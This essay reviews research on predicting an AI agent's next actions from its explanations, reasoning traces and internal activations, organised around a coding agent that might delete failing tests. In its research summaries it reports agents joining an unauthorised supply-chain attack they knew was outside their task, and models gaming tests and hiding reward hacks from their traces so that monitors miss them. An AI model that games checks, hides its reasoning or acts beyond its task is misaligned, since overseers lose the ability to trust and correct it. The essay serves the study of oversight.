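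The explanations were bad because, when an action fitted two strategies, the language model assumed that the agent was following the one the task description suggested, which was rescuing people. When the agent was actually exploring, the model identified the strategy correctly in none of these ambiguous cases when it worked from past actions, and in 90% when it had the tree. A model asked to explain why a coding agent opened the test configuration might similarly assume that the agent is trying to get the dates right, because that is what the developer asked for. The developer would make the same assumption, so she would have no reason to doubt the explanation.

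Even a correct explanation may not help predict an agent's later actions. Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to predict the next action from its own tree-based explanations. For agents that cleared rubble immediately, its accuracy was 80% when the agent was still on its way to a goal, but 40% when the current action completed the goal. The tree branch explained the current action but contained little about the agent's next goal.

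These agents had few possible moves, and the researchers had programmed their strategies, so a small tree could imitate them well. A small tree could not easily imitate an agent that writes its own commands. The experiment is still the closest of these studies to the developer's situation, because people had to name the next action before seeing it.

A different kind of explanation could be easier to apply to her agent. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025) showed people pictures of how the world would have had to look for an agent to act as they wanted. The agent made coffee in a game resembling Minecraft and failed because someone had moved, hidden or removed an object. People who saw the pictures gave the correct cause in 65% of their answers, compared with 27% for people who did not. These answers were about the cause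 of a failure rather than the agent's next action, and the researchers had deliberately made the agent brittle. But this kind of explanation includes a condition that the developer can use to predict what her agent will do. For example, "I would have kept the tests if the library's documentation had listed this format" suggests that the agent will keep the tests when the documentation does list it.

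### Stated judgement and conduct

An overseer might ask an agent what it thinks of an action rather than why it took it. If the agent calls the action harmful, she will naturally expect it not to take that action.

That can be a mistake. OpenAI's agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and joined in anyway.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was running a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents had open internet access and some safety filters were disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how some of the agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations over a sustained period. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, which AISI published in October, analyses why Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 pursued an unauthorised supply-chain attack (an attack on software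 that other people's systems rely on).

An evaluator could use a situation like this to test whether a model's judgement predicts its conduct. She first asks the model, outside the task, whether such an attack would be harmful. If the answer is yes, she runs the task many times in two versions, one unchanged and one that tells the model the target is a real person.

This would test counterfactual simulatability by changing one input. An observer who had heard the model's judgement would predict fewer attacks in the second version. If the model attacked just as often, its judgement would have misled the observer, though the model may not have been lying. When the model is asked whether an action is harmful, the context is short and calm, and the question calls for a moral assessment. During the task, the context contains a goal, hours of work towards it and an obstacle, and the model may continue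 that text quite differently. It might also doubt that the target was real.

Unless someone has run such a test on her agent, an overseer should treat its opinion of an action as weak evidence of whether it will take that action under pressure. The developer would learn more by asking what the agent would do if two tests still failed after an hour, and still more by putting it in that position on a spare copy of the project.

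### Training models to predict themselves

If models describe their own behaviour badly, developers could try training them to do it better. Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a narrower question than "why?". They showed a model its own response and a proposed edit to the prompt, and trained it to say, yes or no, whether the edit would change its behaviour.

Before training, the small Qwen model said yes every time researchers asked whether it would have answered differently if the user hadn't first offered an opinion, so its answers didn't help predict when the opinion mattered. After training on other cases, it said yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't. On new investigations, the trained models did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the conversation.

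That comparison suggests that the models had not gained special insight into themselves. To test this directly, the researchers trained two models on the same data about the first, and the second learned to predict the first as well as the first predicted itself. Earlier studies disagree on whether models have such privileged access. If they lack it, an overseer has no particular reason to ask the agent itself, and could ask a separate model trained on the agent's record.

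In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to state general rules about their behaviour. The model describes how it handles a certain kind of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination, and in a separate context it responds to an actual request of that kind. A judge scores whether the rule fits the response, and training rewards outputs that agree. The researchers can adjust the rule to fit the behaviour, the behaviour to fit the rule, or both.

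The researchers first tried this with imaginary coins. A model learned to produce sequences of heads and tails for 100 named coins, each with its own bias, but was told the biases of only half of them. It could imitate the other coins but could not report their biases. Training it to make its reports agree with its own sequences largely fixed this, even for ten coins left out of that training.

In the main experiment, another model, Gemini, predicted whether Llama-3.1-8B would refuse each of 400 borderline requests, with and without the stated rules. The original rules made Gemini's predictions slightly worse, with a normalised gain of −0.09. After the researchers trained the rules to fit Llama's behaviour, the gain was 0.81. Gemini also used the rules to write new requests that Llama should refuse. Llama refused 36% of these before the training and 92% afterwards, and it still complied with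 nearly all of those it should accept.

Adjusting the behaviour instead made the model safer but no easier to predict. The success rate of harmful requests fell from 15% to 0.5%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1% to 10% and the normalised gain fell to −0.29. Adjusting both gave a gain of 0.66 and let 3.5% of harmful requests succeed.

Knowing an agent's rule can help an overseer even if she dislikes the rule. Pres and colleagues give the example of a model that refuses requests if and only if they contain the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but anyone who knows it can predict exactly which requests the model will refuse. Similarly, if the developer knew that her agent followed the rule "If I can't fix a test in three attempts, I take it off the list", she could forbid the agent to do that.

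A model can make its rules and behaviour agree by keeping the rules vague. Without countermeasures, training often produced the rule "be safe" for every situation, which almost any response satisfies. A model could also be consistent by claiming to refuse everything and then doing so. The researchers countered this by requiring each rule to cover both what the model would produce and what it wouldn't. They also used several judges with conflicting ethical views, because they would interpret a vague rule differently, and penalised refusals that the rule didn't call for.

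The training examples also matter. The small Qwen model rarely refused anything, so there were few refusals to test its rules on, and a vague rule scored as well as a precise one. Pres and colleagues did not test the rules on requests designed to defeat them. They expect the method to miss rare behaviour because it rewards a rule only for fitting responses that appear during training. If a coding agent removes failing tests in one run out of a thousand, its stated rule could omit this behaviour and still fit every response in its training.

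## What an agent's reasoning trace reveals about its next steps

The developer can also read what her agent writes while it works. Suppose that after opening the configuration file it writes, "Both failing tests check the short date format. The new library may need a setting for that. Otherwise these tests could be out of date." It will make its next tool call in a few seconds.

For its readers, an agent writes a plan summary before the work and an explanation after it. Its reasoning trace is part of the work itself, because the model produces its next tool call from a context that includes the trace. If an agent writes in its trace that some tests are out of date, it is probably more likely to remove them. A developer who reads the trace may therefore see some of what determines the next edit, but the model may also choose an edit without using the trace.

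### Why hard tasks force a model to write

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, argues that a model has to use its written reasoning on hard tasks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which read and write text in tokens (words or pieces of words). A transformer produces each token by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer can use results from the layers below it, including their results for earlier tokens, but not results from the layers above. A result from the top layer can therefore reach the lower layers only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token.

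Suppose a model has 60 layers, and each can complete one step of a calculation in which every step needs the result of the one before. After 60 steps the model has to write something down before it can continue, so a 200-step calculation requires it to do this at least three times. Real layers don't divide up the work so neatly, but there is still a limit on how many successive steps a model can complete without writing.

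For sufficiently hard tasks, a model has to use its reasoning trace as working memory. Korbak and colleagues add that people can normally understand the trace, because models learn to write from human text. The second claim is an observation about current models, and nothing in the architecture prevents a model from giving words meanings that people wouldn't recognize.

The argument implies only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. A model could write out the hard part of a task and leave out the objectionable part because that part is easy. The developer's agent may need a long chain of steps to work out how the new library handles time zones, but it can take two lines off a list without writing anything about it beforehand. For steps like that, she has to rely on what Korbak and colleagues call the model's propensity to think out loud, which further training can change. They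 think many of the most severe harms, such as sabotage that requires planning, probably do need extended reasoning, but they leave the question open.

Models can also do more and more reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a trace when their base model, the version trained only to predict text, predicts text better. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), a forum post that collects evidence on this point, describes the two abilities as strongly correlated. According to the commentary *Astra is hard to monitor*, a test by AISI suggested that GPT-6 Astra can solve, without a trace, maths problems that would take a person about half an hour. AISI warned that this estimate may be too high if the model had seen some of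 the problems in training.

Some changes to a model's architecture also let it reason for longer without writing anything down, for example by running information through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Korbak and colleagues warn that models built to reason entirely in internal numbers might not need to put any of their thoughts into words.

The developer may not see the raw trace. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on an agent's permission requests, notes that the reasoning a tool displays is not necessarily the model's full chain of thought. A summary such as "Checking the test configuration" would be accurate but would omit the agent's idea that the tests could be out of date, even if the model had needed to write that idea down.

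### What traces leave out

Even a raw trace can omit what decided the answer. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models questions with two possible answers and added a cue, such as the user's own opinion. They also ran each question without the cue, so they knew when the cue had changed the answer. On general-knowledge questions, one set of cues changed the answers of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b 35% of the time. A second model, the monitor, then read each trace and judged whether the answer would have been different without the cue.

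When the questions asked whether one sentence follows from another, the monitor caught only 12% of the answers that the cue had changed. In one example from a set of moral questions, a user asked whether it was wrong to have eaten her husband's last doughnut, and added that she thought it wasn't. In its trace, the model mentioned her opinion, reasoned that eating a doughnut without permission is a minor matter, and concluded that it wasn't wrong. Without her opinion in the question, the model gave the opposite answer. A reader of the trace would have seen her opinion mentioned but still thought the argument had decided the answer.

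Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) got a more favourable result in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. They had a language model score traces for legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the trace contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same output). Traces from several leading models of the time scored high on these measures when the models worked on difficult benchmarks.

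The two results are compatible. The doughnut trace is easy to follow and contains enough reasoning to reach its conclusion, so it could score well on both measures even though it leaves out the real cause. The tasks also differed in difficulty. A model can often answer a two-choice question without writing anything, so it relies on its trace less than it would on a hard problem.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's written reasoning affects its answer in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. They cut traces off at successive points, had the model continue from each point, and checked whether adding a passage changed the probability of the original answer by more than 10 percentage points. On hard science questions, 42% of traces from gpt-oss-120b contained at least one such passage. On everyday moral judgements, only 15% of traces from the smaller gpt-oss-20b did. This difference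 would be expected from the necessity argument, but the models differed as well as the questions. The test could also miss reasoning whose effect is spread across many sentences.

### Recognising misconduct under way

An overseer can catch an agent misbehaving without a complete account of its reasoning, because one revealing line may be enough. Korbak and colleagues report that models which exploit flaws in their tests or manipulate data often write openly about doing so, in phrases like "Let's hack". They cite studies suggesting that monitors can catch more misbehaviour when they read traces than when they see only actions.

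A trace should help most when the action is ambiguous. If the developer's agent deletes two lines from the test list, it may have established that the tests are obsolete, or it may be deleting them just to make the run pass. The command is the same either way, but the notes before it may differ. Similarly, the July attack alone couldn't have shown that the agents knew it was outside their task, but their reasoning did.

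Anwar and colleagues describe three ways that reading a trace can fail. The trace may lack the information a reader needs, it may contain that information in a form nobody can understand, or the reader may miss it. They consider the first the most serious, because even a better reader can't recover missing information.

One experiment used a small coding model that had already been trained to pass the visible tests while keeping any cheating out of its trace. The trace often described a general solution, but the program just returned the answers the tests expected. A monitor that read only the trace caught 1.4% of the cheating. The researchers chose this model because its traces were uninformative, so the figure is closer to a worst case than a typical result. An overseer who compared the trace with the program would probably have caught much more of the cheating.

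### Model size, length and training

Hase and Potts found that the reasoning traces of larger models were not clearly more revealing to begin with, and their evidence on length is mixed. They used a score that combines the share of influenced answers the monitor catches with the share of uninfluenced answers it correctly leaves alone. Qwen models with 4 billion and 235 billion parameters both scored 35%. Telling gpt-oss-120b to put more effort into its reasoning left its score roughly the same. But when they trained it by rewarding revealing traces, its traces grew from an average of 137 words to 187, which suggests that longer traces tend to reveal more. Having the model rewrite its unhelpful traces worked better and left them about as long as before, so extra length isn't essential.

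Companies have a reason to train models to write shorter reasoning traces, which cost less to produce, but this training can remove useful information. Anwar and colleagues trained gpt-oss-120b to keep its traces short and scored them from 0 to 4 for legibility and coverage combined. On hard science questions, the average score fell from 3.79 to 3.48. They then trained this model to include more information about its output in its traces, which recovered 56% of the loss in score and kept 80% of the reduction in length.

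The same method helped with the coding model that cheated. The model cheated in 27% of its programs instead of 86%, and the monitor caught 37% of the remaining cheating, while its false alarm rate rose only from 2.9% to 3.9%. When the researchers rewarded traces just for being longer, the monitor caught 3.9% of the cheating, so extra length explains little of the improvement in detection.

Hase and Potts rewarded a model for traces that let another model predict how its answer would change, and had the first model rewrite its unhelpful traces to state the cue's influence. On the questions about whether one sentence follows from another, the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught rose from 12% to 87%, with false alarms below 3%. In the doughnut example, the trained model still deferred to the user, but it now disclosed this, writing that it would normally have called the act unacceptable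 but would adjust its answer to fit her view. The training worked much less well for cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect, where the combined score rose only from 53% to 57%.

Training can also make traces less informative. A forum comment in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google DeepMind's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, which analysed a small training run that put direct pressure on the model's written thoughts. The share of reward hacks (ways of scoring well without doing the task properly) that left no sign in the trace rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run that hid the thoughts from the scoring, the model wrote about its hacks at roughly the same rate throughout.

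If companies showed users the raw trace, users could spot problems and report them. But a company that worries about embarrassing traces might train its models to write ones that look safe, which would leave it with complete but less informative traces. This is one reason Korbak and colleagues make no recommendation on whether companies should show users the raw trace.

OpenAI expects traces to become less useful as models become more intelligent. Models are getting better at reasoning without writing, and OpenAI found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase a model's control over what it writes in its trace. It calls measures of these two abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor would do. But *Astra is hard to monitor* quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, which reports that the model's traces contained less evidence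 of misbehaviour than those of earlier models. The high scores that Emmons and colleagues gave 2025 models may therefore be out of date.

### Forecasting what comes next

Suppose the agent writes "I'll take these two tests off the list" and then runs the command. The developer can recognise the misconduct and predict the next step from that sentence, but she has only seconds to act. She would benefit more from knowing at step 20 what the agent will do at step 30 if the tests still fail.

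Anwar and colleagues tested whether a model's unfinished reasoning traces can be used to predict its responses, though the model wasn't acting as an agent. They gave a model with 7 billion parameters requests from three collections used to test whether models comply with harmful instructions. They then cut its traces off partway and had two other language models predict whether the finished response would be safe, based on the request and the partial trace. The table shows balanced accuracy, the average of the share of safe responses and the share of unsafe responses that the predicting model identified correctly. Guessing would score 50%. "After" means after the researchers trained the model to write more informative traces.

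| Collection of requests | GPT-4.1-nano as reader, before | After | Qwen3.5-35B as reader, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% | 70.2% | 63.8% | 74.6% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% | 67.4% | 68.1% | 73.4% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% | 66.1% | 64.5% | 69.8% |

These forecasts are better than guessing but would be little use to the developer. Suppose she thinks there is a 25% chance that her agent will delete the tests, and a reader of its trace predicts correctly 65% of the time, both when it will delete them and when it won't. Her estimate should rise to 38% if the reader predicts a deletion and fall to 15% if the reader predicts none. Both are far above the 2.5% at which she should stop the agent, so the forecast wouldn't change her decision. Even if the reader were right 75% of the time, a prediction of no deletion would only lower her estimate to 10%.

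Stronger readers might do better, since both models were fairly small. But some of the errors came from the traces themselves. Before the training, partial traces more often contained a plan to comply with a harmful request that the finished response didn't carry out. Likewise, an agent that writes "I could take these tests off the list" may be about to reject the idea, and a developer who interrupted it at every such remark would waste a lot of time.

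Hase and Potts tested a different kind of forecast, using the counterfactual simulatability test with a trace in place of an explanation and a language model as the observer. They selected changed questions on which the observer and the model it was predicting disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer couldn't succeed by predicting what it would have answered itself. A trace should be especially useful in such cases. Yet on two of the datasets, seeing the trace as well as the original answer added only 1.5 percentage points to the observer's accuracy. After training to make the traces more useful for prediction, the gain was 2.4 points on one and 3 on the other. On two other datasets, the observer's predictions improved after training only because the answers themselves became a better guide.

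The much larger gains Hong and Roth found from step-by-step reasoning came mostly from what the reasoning revealed about the passage. The observer in Hase and Potts's experiment had less to gain from such help because there were only two possible answers.

Both forecasting experiments concern a model that reasons and then answers, so they are only indirect evidence about agents, which receive new observations between steps. Notes an agent writes before a test run can't take the result into account, so they can help an overseer predict what it will do afterward only if they contain a condition, such as "If these still fail, I'll treat them as obsolete." It would be worth measuring how often agents write such conditions and how often they then act on them.

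The training method that Anwar and colleagues used suggests how an evaluator could measure what a trace adds to a forecast. The evaluator runs the agent several times from the same point, collects the traces, and compares how probable an action is after its own trace with how probable it is on average after all of them:

information from the trace = log₂(probability after its own trace ÷ average probability after all the traces)

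Suppose an agent runs four times, producing one trace per run, and deletes the tests in the first run. The probability of deletion was 80% after the first trace and 10%, 5% and 5% after the others, an average of 25%. The first trace provides log₂(0.8 / 0.25), or about 1.7, bits of information about the deletion. If the probability had been 25% after every trace, each would have provided zero bits, and reading them couldn't have improved the developer's forecast.

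This method uses the model's own probabilities, so it measures how much the trace affects the model's next output. A person may learn less from the same text. The researchers applied the measure to single responses and expect it to become increasingly resource-intensive for agents that take many steps.

### Whether people read traces

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115. Of those surveyed, 74% said they review an agent's changes by hand, and 67% said they check its reasoning trace, logs or record of actions. The survey listed these three as one option, so the share who read the trace itself may be lower. In a later question, 42% said they sometimes read less of the reasoning or skip it because of time, fatigue or the amount of text. One interviewee felt that following the reasoning too closely turned "a user benefiting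 from AI" into "more of a maintainer of AI".

People who read an agent's reasoning trace don't always find what they want. One interviewee had difficulty telling from the reasoning which files the agent might be accessing. Another couldn't tell what instructions an agent had given its sub-agents, the helpers that handle parts of a job. A third said that a tool's reasoning had disappeared once the final answer was ready, when a reviewer might want to compare the two.

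Still, about 73% of survey respondents believed they fully understood how their agents behave, while 63% sometimes doubted that agents were doing what they claimed, so at least a third held both views. Respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so their actual reading may be less thorough than these figures suggest.

In the experiments on traces, the readers were language models, which don't tire or skip pages. A developer who skims will probably catch less. She could have a monitor read the trace, pause the agent whenever the trace mentions removing a test, and show her only that passage. The monitor would sometimes pause the agent over an idea it was about to reject. It would also miss any deletion the agent never wrote about, so she would still need a program that compares the list of tests before and after every edit.

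## What interpretability can show about an agent's plans

If the developer's agent removes the two failing tests from the list without first writing about it, she can't find out beforehand from its reasoning trace. But the model still computes each token of the command from its activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces for every token it processes. Someone who could read those numbers might be able to predict the removal even if the agent hadn't mentioned it.

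Interpretability might also show an overseer things that the agent would describe wrongly if she asked. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the rough size of the sum, another worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1.

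For an overseer, though, the activations are useful only if they contain something about steps the agent hasn't taken yet.

### How researchers look for a plan

Researchers usually begin with a probe, a small classifier that they train to read one property off the activations. Suppose they want to know whether a coding agent is going to delete tests. They run it 1,000 times on jobs where some tests fail, and save the activations at the same point in each run, say just after the second failed repair. They label each recording according to whether the agent later deleted a test. The probe then learns a weight for each activation, so that the weighted sum is high for runs with a deletion and low for the others:

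score = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights, and b is a constant. The expression w · h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. Finally, the researchers test the probe on runs they didn't use to train it.

If the probe does well on the new runs, the activations contain enough information to predict a deletion, but the agent may not have planned one. The activations also encode which tests failed, for example, so the probe may be predicting from the circumstances, such as this agent's tendency to delete tests about time zones. Researchers check for this by training a second probe on the raw input, or on the activations of an untrained network, and comparing its performance with the first probe's.

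A model can also hold information that it never uses. To find out whether an agent uses it, researchers have to alter the agent's activations during a run and watch what the agent does. They may add the probe's weights to the activations, which pushes the probe's score towards "will delete", or copy in activations from a different run, a technique known as activation patching. If the agent's behaviour changes to match, the representation helps to cause that behaviour.

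This matters to overseers as well as scientists, because a probe that relies on circumstances can forecast behaviour well for months and then fail on an unusual job where those circumstances no longer correlate with the behaviour.

### Chess and Sokoban

Some of the clearest evidence of internal planning comes from networks that play games. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied the neural network of Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the engine's search through possible continuations. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for every legal move. It is a transformer, like most language models, but it processes the squares of the board instead of tokens. They guessed that it would store information about a future move on the square where the piece would land.

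The researchers selected 22,500 puzzles that had a single best line of play and that the network solved but a weaker version did not. In 92% of these, a probe on the network correctly predicted the square the player would move to on their second turn. A similar probe on an untrained copy of the network was correct in 15%.

Jenner and colleagues then replaced the network's activations, one square at a time, with those from a slightly altered position. When they did this in a middle layer to the square where that later move lands, the average effect was large enough to cut the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential square other than the altered one and the first move's landing square would typically have cut it only to about 37%. The network was therefore using the later move to choose the first one.

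These puzzles are a favourable sample because the researchers left out every one the network got wrong. An overseer can't leave out an agent's mistakes, and those are the cases that interest her most. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the same network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, though this depends heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) argues that habits learned in training can override the network's look-ahead. If so, an observer could read the line of play correctly and still predict the wrong move.

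In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) read longer plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Planning helps because a careless push can leave a box stuck for good. The agent had learned by trial and error and had no built-in simulator for trying out moves. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would step onto it later, and from which direction, and whether the agent would push a box off it, and in which direction. When the researchers drew these predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets, covering the agent's moves for the rest of the level.

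Bush and colleagues could watch the agent extend its routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and drop some that turned out to be blocked. When they made it stand still for five steps before playing, the predictions became more accurate, presumably because the agent had more time to finish its plan.

The researchers also built levels with a short path, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probes' weights to the agent's activations to mark the short path as "never" and direct the agent down the long one. The agent then took the long path in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Redirecting a box in the same way worked in 56% to 81% of cases. When they used random weights instead, the success rates were about 28% to 34% for the agent's path and 4% to 32% for the box.

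A forecast of the whole job that researchers have checked by intervention is about the best an overseer could hope for. But such a forecast is unusually easy to get in Sokoban, because the agent sees the entire board, every move has a predictable effect, and the researchers could list in advance what a plan would consist of. Nobody has a similar list for a coding agent.

The design of an agent also affects how much its internal state reveals. In *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024) compared agents designed to make explicit plans with agents that weren't. The explicit plans predicted later actions much better than the other agents' neuron activations did. A language-model agent's written plan looks similar, but the agent doesn't have to follow it, as the agents that strayed from their declared plans showed.

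### Rhymes chosen in advance

A language model writes one token at a time, so it could improvise and still produce sensible text. Lindsey and colleagues tested whether Claude 3.5 Haiku improvises when it writes rhyming couplets. After a first line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. A feature is a pattern of activity that corresponds to a recognisable concept. To find these features, they had trained a second, more readable model, with 30 million features, to imitate parts of the first.

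They then changed the plan by suppressing "rabbit", and the model reworded the line to lead up to "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with that word 70% of the time. For instance, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it ended with "verdant green" instead of "night". In the couplet about the carrot, intervening at any token other than the line break did not affect the rhyme.

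The model was therefore planning one line ahead at least some of the time. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, and they say their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so an overseer who finds no sign of a plan can't conclude that there is none.

Other models gave different results. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) trained probes on three families of open models, with up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, the activations at the line break predicted the coming rhyme well. Copying in activations from a couplet with a different rhyme switched the rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but had almost no effect in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models took the rhyme from the last word of the first line while they were writing, and hardly used the information that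 the probes found at the line break.

A researcher who used only probes would have reported that all three models had a plan at the line break, which was true of only one.

Rhyme is also a special case, because the first line fixes the sound the second must end on. In ordinary text, Ma and Rui's probes became less accurate with each additional token ahead, and at eight tokens they were no better than guessing from word frequencies. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also found that models often identify a rhyme ahead of time, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead. *What's the plan?* introduces simpler ways to steer a model towards a rhyme or an answer, which make it practical to test many models.

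Eight tokens would barely cover a short shell command. But an agent could hold a rough intention for much longer than exact words, and a few researchers have looked for such intentions in agents built on language models.

### Agents built on language models

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, had the open model GPT-OSS-20B navigate grids of up to 15 by 15 squares. They trained a probe to predict the model's next ten moves at once, so the probe couldn't work out later moves from earlier ones. They took readings before the model wrote its reasoning and again just afterwards.

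The best probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time from readings taken after its reasoning and 42% from readings taken before, compared with 25% for guessing. Longer plans were much harder to predict. From readings taken before the reasoning, the probe got the next five moves exactly right in at most 7.3% of cases and the next seven in 3.8%. Guessing would get five moves right about once in a thousand tries, so the probe did far better than chance, but an overseer who relied on its five-move forecast would nearly always get at least one move wrong.

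Reasoning seems to have replaced a vague picture of the route with a clearer choice of the next step. This suggests that an overseer would get the best reading of the next action just before it happens, when she has the least time to use it.

Arghal and colleagues also decoded what the model seemed to believe about the grid. About 58% of the model's wrong moves would have been right on the decoded map. Some of that agreement must be luck, since there are only four possible moves and the decoded maps were blurred. But knowing an agent's mistaken beliefs could be as useful as knowing its plan, and would have been in the July break-in.

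It is unclear whether the model uses any of this information. When the researchers patched the activations one layer at a time, at the points their probes had read, the model's moves didn't change. The researchers could change its moves only by altering every layer at once, and only at certain tokens.

Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, studied a setting closer to ordinary tool use. Three models shopped in a simulated web store, where they could search and click for up to 15 steps. The researchers estimated how good a choice each product was by letting the model continue from it 40 times and averaging the results. They then trained a probe to tell from the model's activations which of two products was the better choice.

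In 40% to 44% of cases, depending on the model, the probe identified the better product while the agent preferred the worse one. Luo and colleagues conclude that agents can represent which action is better without reliably acting on it. With the smallest model, the probe and the agent both favoured the better product in 40.4% of cases and both favoured the worse one in 7.4%. An overseer who predicted that the agent would always pick the product the probe rated higher would therefore have been right about 48% of the time. The figures for the other two models are 48% and 51%, so these predictions would have been about as accurate as chance for all three models.

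The probe might have predicted the agent's choices better if it had been trained on them instead of on their quality. Part of what it detected may also have been simple, because word overlap between the product's description and the request was already a good guide to quality. Adding the probe's direction to the activations had limited and inconsistent effects. A different edit, learned from how activations differ between better and worse options, was more successful. Used with the probe, it raised one model's average score in the store from 0.358 to 0.452 out of 1.

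A decision to use a tool may be easier to read than a whole plan. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for such decisions in the activations of reasoning models before the models write the reasoning that appears to justify them. The researchers suppress or strengthen the signal and examine how the reasoning changes. If an agent's decision to edit the test list were readable at that stage, the developer could use a probe to detect it before it appeared in the written reasoning.

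The warning would have to be very accurate to change what she does. She initially put the chance that the agent would delete the tests at 25%, and she should stop it if the chance is above 2.5%. Suppose a probe is right 90% of the time, both when the agent will delete them and when it won't. If the probe predicts no deletion, the chance falls to 3.6%, so she should still stop the agent. She could let it continue after that prediction only if the probe were right at least about 93% of the time.

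### Asking questions about activations

A probe detects only what its makers trained it to detect. If nobody thought to train one on deleted tests, the developer has no probe to check for them. An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers any question about them in ordinary language.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, describe how this works. The researchers run the model they want to study and save some of its activations. They then write a prompt for the oracle that contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" At each placeholder, they add one saved activation to the oracle's own:

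h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖

Here v is the saved activation and h is the oracle's activation at the placeholder. The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. Dividing v by its length and multiplying by the length of h makes it as long as h. The oracle, which is usually a copy of the studied model with extra training, then writes an answer.

The extra training consisted of about a million examples of three kinds. The oracle answered questions about hidden instructions that a model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, and predicted the words just before or after the saved activations. Only the last kind relates to forecasting, and those predictions covered at most 20 tokens.

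Researchers need to know the truth independently to check an oracle's answers, so they test it on models with secrets they planted. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but had learned never to say it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that looks inside the model. In another, a model secretly followed coded instructions. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52%. In one of the three such tests, a method that used only the model's text beat the oracle.

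An activation oracle can give a correct answer that reveals nothing beyond what the text already contained. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) explains that the oracle may reconstruct the surrounding words from the activations and answer from those. If it told the developer that her agent was trying to get the tests to pass, it might only have recovered her own instructions. The paper's proposed improvements include better training conversations, activations from several layers at once, and text that the studied model wrote itself.

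Oracles can also miss concepts that are present in the activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes such blind spots for particular concepts in oracles that have had further training. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a test on safety tasks in which about half of the written answers were too generic to check. One remedy is to ask the oracle the same question several times and keep only the answers that mostly agree, although it could repeat the same mistake every time.

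In November 2026, *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* compared oracles with other ways of catching misconduct and proposed an alternative. The researchers gave Qwen3.6-27B a new role, the observer, alongside its usual role of assistant. Both roles share weights, and the observer can draw on everything the assistant computed. Training rewards the observer only for accurate answers about what the assistant does.

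The evaluation covered flattery, lies, false claims of having run code, and coding agents that proposed to cheat on their tests. Each score below is the average chance that a method rates a randomly chosen case of misconduct as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| The trained observer | 0.907 |
| Asking the assistant after training it to be honest | 0.864 |
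| A more capable model reading the transcript | 0.828 |
| An activation oracle | 0.796 |
| Asking the assistant directly | 0.776 |

The oracle did worse than a model that only read the transcript. The researchers had turned off the assistant's written reasoning to make the task harder. The transcript-reading model might have done even better if it had been able to read that reasoning.

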